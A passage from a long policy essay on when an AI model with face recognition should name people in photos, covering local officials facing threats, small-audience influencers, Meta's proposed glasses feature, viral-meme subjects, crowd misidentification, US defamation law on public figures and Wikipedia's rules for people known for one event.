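Many local officials have reason to fear being recognised. *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey that the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, ran with two partners in five waves between August 2022 and October 2023. The survey went to elected officials in townships, counties and municipalities with at least 1,000 residents. Half of those places had fewer than 5,000, so most of the officials would be strangers to anyone from out of town. Of the 1,744 who answered, 49% reported insults in the previous three months or so, 36% harassment, 18% a threat and 1% a physical attack.

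Only 5% to 7% of the officials answered each wave, which the researchers call typical for surveys of this kind. They weighted the answers to match the size, education and politics of the places surveyed, which changed the main results by no more than two percentage points. But weighting can't correct the results if threatened officials were more willing to answer. Officials also decided for themselves what counted as harassment or a threat. The results could also be too low, because some officials keep quiet for fear of provoking more violence, as the political scientist Alexandra Filindra says in KRCU's *Illinois Professor* (2026).

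Later figures suggest the problem has persisted. A Princeton University survey, which KRCU also cites, found that more than half of the officials had faced some form of hostility in 2026, and that 76% were less willing to take part in at least one political or civic activity because of it. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) reports that Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, recorded 74% more threats and harassment against local elected officials in 2024 than in 2022. Hiller (2026) reports that mayors face disproportionately high rates. However, the Brennan Center (2026) found that among people who run elections, the share reporting threats, harassment or abuse fell from 38% in 2025 to 32% in 2026.

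None of this measures what would happen if assistants named officials. Ramachandran and colleagues print every question they analysed, and none covers how a hostile person found out who the official was. In many cases the person probably knew already. HSToday's *Expanded Dataset on Threats to America's Public Servants Reveals Increasing Threats* reports that local officials are much more likely than federal ones to receive threats from people they know or work with. The Brennan Center found that 65% of threatened election officials had received a threat in person, most commonly at the office, where an assistant's refusal to identify a face would not have hindered the person making the threat.

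It might make a difference elsewhere. Princeton researchers interviewed 30 public servants about threats for a study that the Anchorage Daily News' *At all levels of public office, threats now come with the job* (2023) describes. In a town of 500, its lead author said, everybody knows who you are. Some officials had stopped wanting to go to the grocery store, and some used a pharmacy in the next town. In the next town they were strangers again, and an assistant that named them from a snapshot would take that away. A rule limited to official settings would leave them unnamed there, since nobody does council business in the queue at a pharmacy. It would also avoid pointing out the relatives who happen to be with them, against whom reported threats have risen steeply since 2015, according to HSToday. (That count comes from news reports, so part of the rise may reflect more coverage.)

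### The names are already public

One argument for naming officials is that their names are already public. They appear on ballots, in minutes and often on a public payroll. The headshots McDonald legally obtained were public records too, as Biometric Update's *Biometric tools shift from control to resistance* points out. If anyone may look up who polices Los Angeles, an assistant that supplies one of those names would seem to reveal nothing new.

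But a public record usually leads from a name or an office to a face, and someone with a photo of a stranger needs to get from the face to a name. The protection this gives depends on the number of faces. Comparing a snapshot with nine portraits on a council's website takes perhaps 20 seconds. Going through 9,000 headshots at two seconds each takes five hours, so few people would have bothered before McDonald built his site. The reply is therefore much stronger for the councillor than for a patrol officer, although the law counts both as public officials.

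An assistant can often help identify an on-duty officer without using his face. It can read out the name or number on his badge, note the time and place, and explain how to file a complaint. That is enough for most people, unless the officer has covered his badge. A face match might then be the only way to identify him, but it would also carry the greatest risk of accusing the wrong officer.

At a council meeting, an assistant that never named anyone by face could still open the council's web page so that a resident could compare the portraits with the person speaking. A blind resident can't make that comparison, and if there is no nameplate for the assistant to read or introduction to hear, she will have to ask someone.

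## Should a model name influencers with small audiences?

The baker doesn't make decisions on anyone's behalf, so the argument for naming a councillor because of her power doesn't apply. The argument for naming the baker is that she asked for attention by posting videos where anyone can watch them, and she would like more viewers. But she wants that attention for her bread and her shop, and she may not want it while she is waiting for a bus.

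### Fame as something people do

The media scholar Theresa Senft introduced the idea of micro-celebrity in her research on women who broadcast their home lives by webcam, later published as *Camgirls* (2008). She described it as a style of online performance in which people use video, blogs and social networks to make themselves more popular. Unlike film stars, who have traditionally kept some distance from their audience, these women kept their viewers by talking to them. Alice Marwick saw the same habits in the San Francisco technology workers she studied for *Status Update* (2013). They treated their followers as fans, kept up a consistent public image and shared personal details to hold people's interest.

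Neither account depends on a number of followers. A follower threshold doesn't measure this behavior, which someone with 300 followers may show and someone with 300,000 may not. Follower counts are easier for software to check, though, because judging how people behave would require reading their posts. Marwick also noticed that some people become micro-celebrities because others treat them as famous, as when gossip blogs follow a start-up founder who may never have asked for an audience.

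A public account is weak evidence of what its owner wanted. The baker's is public because she is seeking attention. A nurse who posts knitting patterns may accept attention from knitters without wanting her patients to find her. The film star's sister may have opened an account years ago to see her friends' holiday pictures and never looked at the privacy settings. Instagram makes adults' accounts public by default, so all three accounts would look the same to software that checked only whether they were public. (Instagram doesn't let business accounts be private, so the baker may not have had a choice either.)

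European privacy regulators have drawn similar distinctions. EU law generally restricts the use of sensitive data, with an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". In its guidelines on targeting social media users, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, considers whether the person actively changed a private default to a public one. In its guidelines on police use of face recognition, the Board adds that publishing a photo does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. On that reasoning, even the baker did not make the biometric data used to match her face public by posting her videos.

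### Well known to jet-ski enthusiasts

American defamation law has a category for people who are public on one subject, the limited-purpose public figure, and courts have applied it to people known mainly online. In *Hibdon v. Grabowski* (2005), a man who modified jet skis and had written about his successes in an online newsgroup sued over hostile posts there. A Tennessee appeals court treated him as a limited-purpose public figure, although few people outside the sport could have heard of him.

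In *Fairbanks v. Roller* (2018), an online political commentator with a large Twitter following sued a journalist over a tweet. The commentator had made a hand sign while posing for a photo in the White House press room, and the journalist described it as a white-power gesture. A federal court in Washington held that the commentator was a limited-purpose public figure and dismissed her suit because she had not plausibly alleged actual malice.

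Both had joined an argument, which the baker hasn't. Courts have been less willing to treat people as public figures merely for selling things. In *Vegod v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1979), California's supreme court held that businesses did not become public figures by advertising a closing-down sale. *Makaeff v. Trump University* (2013) reached the opposite result for a company that had advertised property courses aggressively, on a large scale and with controversial claims. The baker's case is much closer to *Vegod*. If she told her followers that her sourdough was safe for people with coeliac disease and fought with doctors about it, she might become a public figure on that subject, but she would still be a private person in the rest of her life.

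Justice Neil Gorsuch (2021) observed that the media are now so segmented that someone can be famous in certain channels and unknown in most others. He was dissenting from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Shkelzen Berisha v. Guy Lawson, et al*, so his observation is not law. Berisha, the son of a former Albanian prime minister, had sued over a book that linked him to arms dealing, and lost because the lower courts treated him as a public figure.

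He was also writing about libel. He complained, as Courthouse News reported, that the actual-malice rule leaves far more people without redress than anyone had predicted, partly because social media can make people "famous" overnight. The Court has not agreed to reconsider the rule. In June 2026 it turned away a similar request from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, over a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas (2026) that Gorsuch joined. Still, his observation describes the baker well. If she is famous in only one channel, a model has a reason to name her to people who come across her there, and much less reason to name her to everyone else.

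### Meta's glasses and the public-account test

Meta has reportedly considered using public accounts to decide whom its smart glasses could name. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a February New York Times report about the feature, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's assistant. Wearers would not be able to look up just anyone, and Meta was still deciding who should be recognisable. One option was people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform, and another was people the wearer might not know who had a public account on a site such as Instagram.

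That limit would exclude fewer people than it seems to. Instagram has about three billion monthly users, and the limit would allow naming the sister as well as the baker if both had public accounts. It would also apply people's choice about sharing photos to a use that many of them could not have had in mind, because they made their accounts public, or left them public, before anyone sold glasses that could recognise a face.

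Meta told the New York Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything. In an April statement, it said, "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not." Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks Its Smart Glasses Could Stalk People in a Thoughtful Way* prints the statement in full.

Privacy and civil liberties groups opposed the feature before it became a product. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and nine states to block it, warning of stalking and of wearers identifying people at protests, places of worship and medical clinics. The digital rights group EFF argued it would violate the privacy of millions and cost Meta billions of dollars in legal battles. More than 70 civil liberties groups called on Meta in April to abandon the plan, according to Straight Arrow News' *Smart glasses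 users were secretly recording others* (2026). An internal Meta memo had made the opposition angrier with its proposal to launch during a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other things.

According to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate* (2026), the NameTag code that Meta removed in June reportedly also cropped faces it could not match with those on the wearer's phone and stored them for later processing. Meta had separately licensed face recognition software from another company, ROC, for internal development, with a limit of 10 million face templates. The size of the licence doesn't show what Meta meant to do with it, though 10 million is far more people than any wearer would know.

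As with the Los Angeles police headshots, a list that long would also need very accurate software. To keep a stranger's chance of being wrongly matched to someone on the list at 1%, the false-match rate for each face has to be about 0.01 divided by the number of faces.

| Who is on the list | Faces | Highest tolerable rate of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| People the wearer has met | 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
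| As many as the ROC licence allowed | 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Public accounts (an assumed number) | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Some relatives and lookalikes have nearly the same face, which makes the lower two rates very hard to reach. A test based on public accounts would therefore lead a model to misname some people as well as expose others.

In July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a much narrower feature. The glasses would recognise only people the wearer had met in person while wearing them, and would store their faces on the wearer's device. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* reports his argument that blind people most often ask Meta which people they know are in the room, and that people with brain injuries ask for help remembering whom they are talking to. This is a strong case for recognising acquaintances,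 but it doesn't support the public-account test, because neither group needs the glasses to identify strangers for these purposes.

In Bosworth's description, either the other person introduces themselves or the wearer tells the glasses to remember them. A customer who buys one loaf has met the baker in person, and if he can store her face without asking, the glasses could still alert him whenever she walks past. The earlier option of recognising people the wearer knows through a Meta platform has a similar weakness, because 8,000 people follow her and may feel they know her, though she knows hardly any of them.

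Meta's patent application, published in August, mentions settings that could stop other people from searching for someone's identity. Biometric Update asks whether the wearer's settings would count or those of the person in front of the camera. For the sister, the default setting would matter just as much. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another privacy group, responded to the application by warning of the risk to victims of stalking and domestic violence, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s facial recognition smart glasses idea just resurfaced in a patent*.

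By December 2026 Meta had still not launched face recognition in its glasses. In privacy material for Hong Kong published in November, Meta said it neither offers nor is developing a way to identify strangers through them, according to am730's *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施* (2026). That seems to rule out the public-account option for now, though not Bosworth's. Google's policies prohibit using its own glasses to identify any bystander, but Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* could not establish whether the operating system would stop an outside developer's app from doing so.

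The legal position in Europe is unsettled. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, warned that some biometric features in glasses could be illegal. A Dutch consumer association, Consumentenbond, is also asking a court to order changes to Meta's glasses or ban their sale. Meta had said that software makes faces unrecognisable before pictures for its assistant reach the company's servers, which would also prevent the assistant from naming anyone by face. The association says it found clearly recognisable faces in what the glasses sent. Meta denies processing data unlawfully, and a ruling is due by 24 December.

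### Her own video and a stranger's photo

Suppose someone sees an uncaptioned clip of the baker shaping a loaf and asks an assistant who she is. Naming her shop helps her, and refusing would deny her the attention she is trying to get. The viewer may follow her or buy bread, and if another account has copied the clip without credit, the viewer learns whose it is.

Suppose a man photographs her on a train and asks the same question. He already knows where she is, and with her name he can find her again tomorrow, because the shop has an address and opening hours. If he instead finds the picture in an online album from a street festival, naming her lets him learn where she was and perhaps whom she was with. Someone could run an assistant over hundreds of such pictures to learn where she spends her weekends. A rule based only on whether she is a public figure would give the same answer for all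 of these pictures.

Creators have good reason to worry about such people. Google researchers surveyed 135 creators for *"It's Common and a Part of Being a Content Creator"* (2022). Nearly all could recall at least one incident of hate or harassment, and about one in three faced attacks regularly. These figures cover everything from toxic comments to stalking, so they don't show how often a stranger turns up at a creator's door. The survey also focused on people with large audiences. The baker has fewer viewers, but she has no manager to read her messages, and her customers know where she works.

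Even a small audience can include someone dangerous. Suppose an influencer has 8,000 followers, and one person in 10,000 would be willing to follow her home (an invented figure). The chance that her audience includes at least one such person would be 1 − 0.9999^8,000, or about 55%.

Withholding the baker's name would not stop a follower who already knows it and wants her address. In 2019 Japanese media reported that a man had attacked a young pop singer in Tokyo after working out which station she used from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie. He already knew who she was. OpenAI's o3 could probably tell a user roughly where the baker had filmed her kitchen, and an assistant that did so while declining to name her might harm her more than one that gave her name.

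A model can seldom be certain whether a picture comes from the baker's own video, because a still of her at the counter looks much like a customer's photo. If her account handle is visible in the picture, the assistant can read it out. If not, an assistant with image search can look for copies of the picture instead of matching her face. That search could trace a copied clip to the original on her account, but it would find no original for a new photo that a man took of her on a train. This way, the assistant could credit her for her work without making her recognisable everywhere else.

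The method is imperfect because some image searches also return pictures of similar-looking people, which the assistant would have to ignore. It also suits the baker only because she posted the original, and the same search could expose the man asleep at the wedding. Her decision to publish covers only herself, not the apprentice behind her, a customer in the queue or a child in a family channel.

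### A handle or a legal name

Many creators use a pseudonym, and some never show their face. The Minecraft player known as Dream had tens of millions of subscribers before he showed his face in 2022. A model can't learn a face that nobody has published, but it could learn one from a leaked photo captioned with the account's name, and the model's developer could not easily remove that knowledge afterwards. If a user uploads a photo and asks whether it shows a creator who hides their face, the model should neither confirm nor deny it.

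For someone like the baker, the obvious compromise is to give her handle and leave out her legal name. Her viewers know her by the shop's name, which is all they need to find more of her videos. Her legal name could lead people to her property records, relatives and old addresses.

In *The Author of a Blog v Times Newspapers* (2009), a police detective who blogged anonymously about his work asked the High Court to stop The Times from naming him. The judge refused, reasoning that blogging is essentially a public activity, and the newspaper named him. It later emerged that one of its reporters had hacked the detective's email. But the judge was deciding whether to restrict a newspaper's reporting on a police officer's criticisms of the government and the police. An assistant that declines to look up a baker's surname doesn't stop anyone from publishing it, so its developer can set a stricter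 rule than the court did.

Revealing a handle can also be more dangerous than revealing a legal name. Thousands of people may share the baker's legal name, but only one account has her handle, and it leads to pictures of her and ways to reach her. For some people, the secret is the link between the handle and their ordinary life. In 2020 the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names took it offline because the New York Times intended to print his surname, which determined readers could already find. One of his objections was that patients who looked up their doctor would find the blog. A patient who uploaded a photo of him would also have found it if the assistant had given only the blog's name and not his surname. A performer in adult films has even more to lose if a neighbour can do this.

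The handle is a reasonable answer when the picture comes from work the creator publishes under it. When the picture comes from the rest of their life, the model should give neither the handle nor the legal name. If a creator uses a legal name on the account, the model can repeat it in connection with that work, but it should check that the creator chose to publish it. Germany requires people who run commercial websites and accounts to publish a name and postal address there, so a baker who works from her kitchen may have made her name and home address public only because the law required it.

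Some users do need an influencer's legal name. A follower who lost his savings in an investment scheme that a creator promoted can't easily sue someone he knows only by a handle. An assistant can still help him without analysing the creator's face, by looking for a registered company, pointing him to the payment records and explaining how to report the account. If he has only the face and a handle that no longer exists, the assistant will probably have to send him to the police or a lawyer, who can ask the platform for the name.

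## Should a model name someone known for one viral photo or video?

The councillor stood for election and the baker posts videos, so both chose to do what made them known, whereas the man asleep in his chair only went to a wedding. He never wanted an audience, though far more people may know his face than either woman's. A model that treated a widely known face as a sign of consent would be most likely to name him when the joke was most popular.

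A better rule is for the model to identify the picture without naming the person in it. This requires the model to treat the two as separate tasks, even when it could do both.

### The picture and the person in it

Someone who uploads the 2016 picture and asks "who is this?" usually wants to understand the joke. A father whose daughter sent him the picture without explanation, for example, doesn't need the man's surname. An assistant can tell him that the picture shows a wedding guest, that it spread as a joke in 2016, and what people mean when they send it.

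A model may recognize the picture easily but hardly recognize the man in other photos, because the captions on the picture's many copies repeat the joke and leave out his name. Even ten thousand copies show his face from only one angle, in the same light, with his eyes shut. Developers also often remove near-identical images before training, so the model may train on only some of the copies.

This makes it hard to predict whether a model would recognise him in a new photo. In the smaller experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues, the models learned actors' faces from sets of different photographs. Fifty copies of one photograph contain much less information about a face. A model could recognise the famous picture from the chair, the suit and the table behind him, but fail to recognise the same man in a photo taken on a train.

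A developer could test whether a model recognizes the person or only the famous picture. The test needs three images of someone who has agreed to take part: the famous picture, the same picture with the face covered, and a new photo. If the model still identifies the picture with the face covered, it doesn't need the face to do so. Only the new photo tests whether it has learned what the person looks like.

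Telling a user which meme a famous picture comes from does little harm, but linking a new photo of the same person to that meme could do a lot. Suppose a passenger photographs a man on a train and an assistant replies that he is the sleeping wedding guest. Even without knowing his name, the passenger can now connect him to the joke he would most like to keep out of his daily life, and can laugh at him in person or post the new photo beside the old one.

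| What the user uploads | Explain the joke? | Give his name? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 picture | Yes | No |
| A cartoon or parody of it | Yes | No |
| A new photo of him on a train | No | No |
| A news portrait whose caption names him, from an interview he chose to give about the picture | Yes | Yes |

Some nicknames are insults, so an assistant should be careful about repeating them. Internet users often call a woman a "Karen" when they think she has acted entitled. An assistant can describe what happened in a video of her without calling her that.

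### The school video that became "Star Wars Kid"

In November 2002 Ghyslain Raza, a 14-year-old in Quebec, filmed himself in his school's studio swinging a golf ball retriever like a lightsaber. He left the tape at school, where, as Know Your Meme recounts, other students found it; they made a digital copy and uploaded it. By the following spring people around the world were watching it as "Star Wars Kid". A marketing company estimated in 2006 that it had been viewed 900 million times, though so many copies were circulating that nobody could count the views reliably.

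The boy in the "Star Wars Kid" video left his school to study with a private tutor after students climbed on tables and chanted at him. His family sued the families of four schoolmates for 250,000 Canadian dollars and settled in April 2006. Strangers also recognised him in public and called out his name and nickname, according to a press report quoted in Portigal's *‘Star Wars Kid’ settles*. A model that named him from a new photo would let anyone with a phone connect him to the video as those strangers did.

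Many people who watched the video liked Raza. More than 400 donated money for a present, and over 140,000 signed a petition to give him a part in a Star Wars film. He turned down invitations from talk shows because he thought they wanted a circus act. Andy Baio, the blogger who gave the video its nickname, later wrote that he regretted posting it without consent and that "it was obvious it was never meant to be seen" (quoted in Ingram, *In the Shadow of the Star Wars Kid*). Plenty of friendly people wanted to find Raza when he wanted to be left alone, so an assistant can't decide whether to name someone by judging whether the user is friendly.

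In May 2013 Raza began speaking about the video under his own name to help other young people who were being bullied. He later took part in a documentary, released in 2022. An assistant shown the video today can reasonably name him and explain why he came forward, since refusing would leave out the part of the story he chose to tell. The same answer in 2012 would have exposed him because he had not yet chosen to speak publicly, even though determined people could already find his name.

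Other people have made money from their viral photos. Zoë Roth was four when her father photographed her smiling in front of a burning house, and the picture became the meme "Disaster Girl". In 2021 she sold the original as an NFT, a digital token that records ownership, for about half a million dollars, and gave interviews about it. An assistant can name her as the girl in that picture, but like the baker, she hasn't agreed to let strangers identify her from photos they take in the street.

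A sale is weaker evidence of consent to being named than it may seem. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so the guest who took the 2016 picture could sell it even if the man in it wanted to stay anonymous. A stock-photo model is paid to appear in advertisements but may not expect customers to learn who she is. A person's choice to discuss the picture publicly under their own name is better evidence. An assistant with web search could look for an interview, which a count of web pages containing the name would not reveal.

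### When a crowd looks for a name

On 5 September 2025, a man at a baseball game in Miami picked up a home-run ball and gave it to a boy. A woman then confronted him, and he took the ball out of the boy's glove and handed it to her, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025). A video of the dispute spread, and people online tried to find out who she was.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phillies Karen's identity is internet vigilantes' latest target* (2025) describes how people trying to identify a woman in a viral video from a Phillies game in Florida settled on the wrong person, a New Jersey woman with short blond hair. Her full name trended on X, and people harassed her online for about a day and a half. She wrote on Facebook that she hadn't been anywhere near Florida, supported a different team, and was about 20 years older than the woman in the video. Others then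 claimed that the woman in the video worked for a New Jersey school district, which replied that she never had. Three days after the game, nobody had established who she was.

People searching for a stranger from a short clip tend to find someone who looks like her. If only one woman in 100,000 resembled her closely enough to fool viewers, there would still be more than 1,000 such women in the United States. The number of people who repeat a name is little evidence that it's correct, because they may all be copying the same guess. Many people repeated the mistaken guess that named the woman in New Jersey.

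An assistant that searched the web that weekend could easily have found her name and repeated it. Her denial might not have prevented this, because it put her name on another page about the dispute. A model trained later might also learn the mistake from old posts that pair the real woman's picture with the wrong name. A correction without the picture would do little to break that association.

Something similar happened in 2023 after a woman ranted at a worker in a pizzeria in Hatboro, Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that people on social media named three uninvolved women before the police named a suspect. They published the women's phone numbers and addresses, and the women received threats and feared for their jobs. The police twice asked people to stop. They eventually charged someone else with ethnic intimidation and harassment, which suggests that the law could deal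 with her without the public identifying her.

Online crowds also identify people correctly. In July 2025 a "kiss cam", which shows couples in an audience on a big screen, showed two people at a Coldplay concert whom viewers suspected of having an affair. Within a day, viewers had identified them as the chief executive and the head of human resources of the same technology company. Both resigned. Shortly before the baseball game, people online correctly identified a businessman who had taken a hat that a tennis player was handing to a child. He apologised and returned it.

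Some people would defend naming because it helped the child get the hat back. But the people who wanted the hat returned had a specific complaint against one man, while most viewers of the concert video had no complaint against the couple. The couple's employer did have an interest in how two senior staff behaved, but it could recognise them without help. Naming them accurately satisfied other people's curiosity and did the couple considerable harm.

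The same search methods are also popular for finding people who have done nothing to attract criticism. Gilbert, Wei and Kotut (2025), in *TikTok, Do Your Thing*, studied a trend in which users post a recording of an attractive stranger and ask viewers to find them. The researchers counted 19 of 60 videos as leading to a successful identification. Of the 1,901 comments collected, 883 supported the search and 310 disapproved. The comments collected were mostly those with the most engagement, so they may not represent everyone who watched.

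The researchers counted an identification among the 19 successes if someone who looked like the stranger replied to the video, or if several commenters gave the same name or account. The identification of the woman in New Jersey would also have met the second criterion. The researchers also searched for videos rather than drawing a random sample, so the study doesn't show that attempts to identify strangers this way succeed about a third of the time.

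Face search makes this easier. 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* (September 2023) described an account with 90,000 followers that named ordinary people, many of whom had appeared in other viral videos. Its owner took a screenshot, cropped the face and ran it through face recognition software, which IAPP's *Social account uses facial recognition to dox other users* (2023) identifies as PimEyes. The resulting video showed the person's full name, social media profiles and sometimes employer. TikTok declined to remove the account, but its owner deleted dozens of videos after the coverage. One man the account had named told 404 Media he was glad the video about him was gone.

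That account needed one person willing to do the search and an audience willing to watch. If an assistant named viral people, viewers wouldn't need that person. Each could upload a screenshot and get a name privately, so there would be no public video for anyone to report or delete.

### Why courts rarely find an involuntary public figure

American courts have read the term "involuntary public figure" much more narrowly than it sounds. The leading example is *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985). Merle Dameron was the only air traffic controller on duty at Dulles airport, near Washington, on the day in 1974 when an airliner crashed into a mountain, killing 92 people. In 1982 a magazine article on air safety said controllers were partly to blame. Dameron sued, insisting he was not at fault.

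The article didn't name him, and readers could identify him only because newspapers had printed his name and likeness after the crash. Judge Abner Mikva, writing for a federal appeals court, accepted that Dameron had been unknown before the crash and had never tried to profit from it. But the cause of the crash was a public controversy, the article's claim concerned that controversy, and Dameron had been central to it, testifying for many hours at public hearings. Mikva wrote that "sheer bad luck" had made him a public figure for discussion of that crash. He therefore had to prove actual malice, which he hadn't alleged, and he lost.

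The court distinguished Dameron from Mary Alice Firestone, whose divorce had also received heavy newspaper coverage. The Supreme Court had treated her as a private person in 1976 because public curiosity about a marriage does not make the marriage a public controversy. The kiss-cam couple could make the same argument.

In 1999 another federal appeals court narrowed the category further. Ida Maxwell Wells was a secretary at the Democratic National Committee when burglars broke into its Watergate offices in 1972. Decades later G. Gordon Liddy, who had helped plan the burglary, told audiences that her desk had contained photographs of prostitutes. He relied on a single source whom the judges considered unreliable. The trial court followed *Dameron* and held that misfortune had made Wells an involuntary public figure.

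The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Wells v. Liddy* (1999). It observed that bad luck is fairly common, whereas the Supreme Court had said that involuntary public figures must be exceedingly rare. If chance involvement in a public matter were enough to make someone a public figure, almost anyone mentioned in the news would have to prove actual malice. The Supreme Court had already rejected a rule with that effect in *Gertz*.

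Under the Fourth Circuit's test, the publisher must show that the person was a central figure in a significant public controversy and a regular focus of its coverage. The disputed statement must be part of the discussion of that controversy, which must have existed beforehand. The person must also have acted, or failed to act when they should have, in a situation where a reasonable person would have expected publicity. They must still have been a public figure when the statement appeared. Wells was a minor figure in the coverage. One of the main books promoting the theory about her office mentioned her on six of its roughly 500 pages.

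The judges also didn't hold her few contacts with the press against her. She had written to a newspaper to answer an allegation and spoken to reporters who approached her for her memories of the break-in. Someone trying to correct a lie isn't necessarily seeking fame. By the same reasoning, the New Jersey woman didn't become a public figure by posting her denial. An assistant that treats interviews as evidence of consent should check why the person gave them.

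Most people who become famous by chance will fail the Fourth Circuit's test. The man at the wedding would fail because there was no controversy and he had no reason to expect a nap to attract publicity. The woman at the baseball game is a harder case. She confronted a stranger in a stadium where cameras were filming, and the court included "community values" among the serious issues that can create a public controversy. A lawyer could argue that the outrage over the ball was about how adults should treat children. Few judges would be likely to agree, and even if they did, she would be a public figure only for discussion of that incident.

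Other courts have also been reluctant to use the category. In *Khawar v. Globe International* (1998), which the Fourth Circuit cited, a tabloid had printed a picture of a man standing near Robert Kennedy shortly before Kennedy's murder and repeated a book's claim that the man was the killer. He was a photojournalist with no part in the crime. California's supreme court treated him as a private person, although the controversy was highly public and the picture put him at the scene. In a case about a high-school student, Justice Davis (2003) of West Virginia's highest court set out a test close to the one in *Wells*. Two justices dissented from Davis's opinion because they thought society had already made such students public figures, however undesirable that was.

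Judges can often avoid deciding whether someone became a public figure involuntarily by finding that the person chose a public role. When one of the US Navy's first two women combat pilots sued a critic, she challenged the reasoning in *Dameron*, but Judge Rogers (2003) treated whether she was a voluntary public figure as the main issue. The court held that she was, because she chose to fly combat jets, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Former female Navy lieutenant a public figure, court rules* (2003). Some lawyers would drop the involuntary category altogether, as *The Involuntary Public Figure Class of Gertz v. Robert Welch* recommends.

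The Supreme Court's reasons for asking more of public figures also fit these people badly. The Court said that public figures can usually answer false claims through the press and have accepted the risk of attention. Neither was true of the man at the wedding when his picture spread. The Fourth Circuit warned that calling someone a public figure "in a sense makes her name and her reputation public property". A developer whose naming rule covered anyone "famous online" would do this to far more people than the courts have.

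### Wikipedia's rule for people known for one event

Wikipedia's editors face a decision closer to the one a model has to make, because they choose whether to connect a name with an event for readers everywhere. Under the site's policy on biographies of living persons, they are supposed to respect people's privacy, consider possible harm and remove badly sourced contentious claims at once. The policy's rule on people known for one event is that editors should generally not write a separate article about someone if reliable sources cover the person only in connection with that event, the person is otherwise likely to stay out of public life, and either the event was not significant or the person's part in it was not substantial or well documented. Editors can write about the event instead.

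Much depends on the second condition. Wikipedia's essay *Who is a low-profile individual* defines the term as someone, usually notable for a single event, who has not sought public attention. The essay explains the policy but isn't binding. Another Wikipedia page, *What is one event*, gives the example of a city manager who made national news when he lost his job because of his wife's career, then disappeared from the news. It contrasts people like him with those who continue to receive public attention for new activities, such as "Joe the Plumber", an Ohio man who became known for questioning Barack Obama during the 2008 election and later ran for Congress.

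Wikipedia's one-event rule covers whether someone gets their own article, so it doesn't stop editors from naming them in an article about the event. On naming, the policy advises caution with private people and says it is often better to leave out a name that has not been widely published, especially if readers would lose little context. The article on the "Star Wars Kid" video names Raza. He has publicly accepted the connection, so the name now helps readers understand what he did afterwards.

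A model could use the same test of whether leaving out a name loses context. It can fully explain the wedding picture without the man's name, and the baseball dispute makes sense as an argument between two adults over a ball. To understand why the kiss-cam couple resigned, readers need to know their jobs and that they worked together, but not their names. The test would rarely require naming someone known only for a viral event.

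Wikipedia's requirement for reliable sources would also have helped the New Jersey woman, because posts on X don't count as a reliable source, even in the thousands. A developer could have an assistant ignore names that appear only on social media, however often they appear. This wouldn't protect someone whom a newspaper had correctly named against their wishes, so the assistant would still have to consider whether the user needed the name.

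### Does it matter that the name is already online?

TikTok defended leaving the face-search account up by saying it believed the account used only public information. An assistant's developer could defend naming the man at the wedding the same way if a page already gives his name.

In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman offer a way to answer this. They argue that online information can still be obscure if people can't easily find or understand it. They give four factors that make information less obscure: a search finds it, people can open it without a password or similar barrier, it identifies someone, and a reader can understand it.

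Suppose that another guest put an album of the wedding online in 2016, with a caption that lists everyone at the sleeping man's table. The album doesn't mention the joke, which began later. An assistant that found it could change his situation in several ways:

| Factor | Before anyone asks the assistant | What the assistant would change |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | Searches for the picture return thousands of jokes | It picks out the album |
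| Access | Anyone with the address can open the album | Nothing |
| Identification | The jokes don't include his name | It connects his name with the joke |
| Clarity | The caption lists eight guests without saying which one became famous | It works out which name is his |

Every fact in the assistant's answer was already public, but the assistant connects those facts, and without that connection, strangers could not find him.

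As with the police headshots, a public name becomes less private when finding it takes less effort. Suppose that 100 people a day still look at the picture, and finding the man takes an hour. If one viewer in 10,000 bothers, about four people a year will find him. If asking an assistant takes five seconds and one viewer in ten does so, the number rises to 3,650 a year. (These figures are invented.)

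People may also not know what is online about them. Allyn (2023), reporting for NPR, uploaded his own photo to PimEyes and got back pictures he hadn't known were on the internet. Until then, he couldn't have asked anyone to take them down, and it is hard to argue that he had agreed to strangers finding them.

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this idea in 1989, when it allowed the FBI to withhold a compiled criminal record from reporters. Some of the details might have been available in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court recognised a privacy interest in their "practical obscurity". In *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, decided the same year, it held that a newspaper could not be made to pay damages for printing a crime victim's name that it had lawfully obtained from the police. The decisions are compatible because the first was about whether the government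 had to release a file, while the second was about punishing a newspaper for what it published. Neither decision requires a company to design an assistant that finds names.

Obscurity does least to stop determined people. Someone obsessed with the man at the wedding may spend an hour looking for him or pay for a face search. This is a serious limit, because such a person may be more dangerous than thousands of idle viewers. But idle viewers can do harm together, as they did when the women wrongly named after the pizzeria incident received threats. An assistant can make it harder for a crowd to form, even if it can't stop one persistent searcher.

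Obscurity is also fragile, since one person who finds a name can post it for everyone. Within a day of the concert, anyone could identify the kiss-cam couple by searching for a description of the event, so an assistant that refused to name them from the famous clip would have protected them very little that week. It could protect them much more in a new photo. If a stranger photographs one of them at lunch in another town two years later, an assistant that mentions neither the name nor the concert leaves the stranger with nothing to search for.

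## Should a model name the relatives of celebrities?

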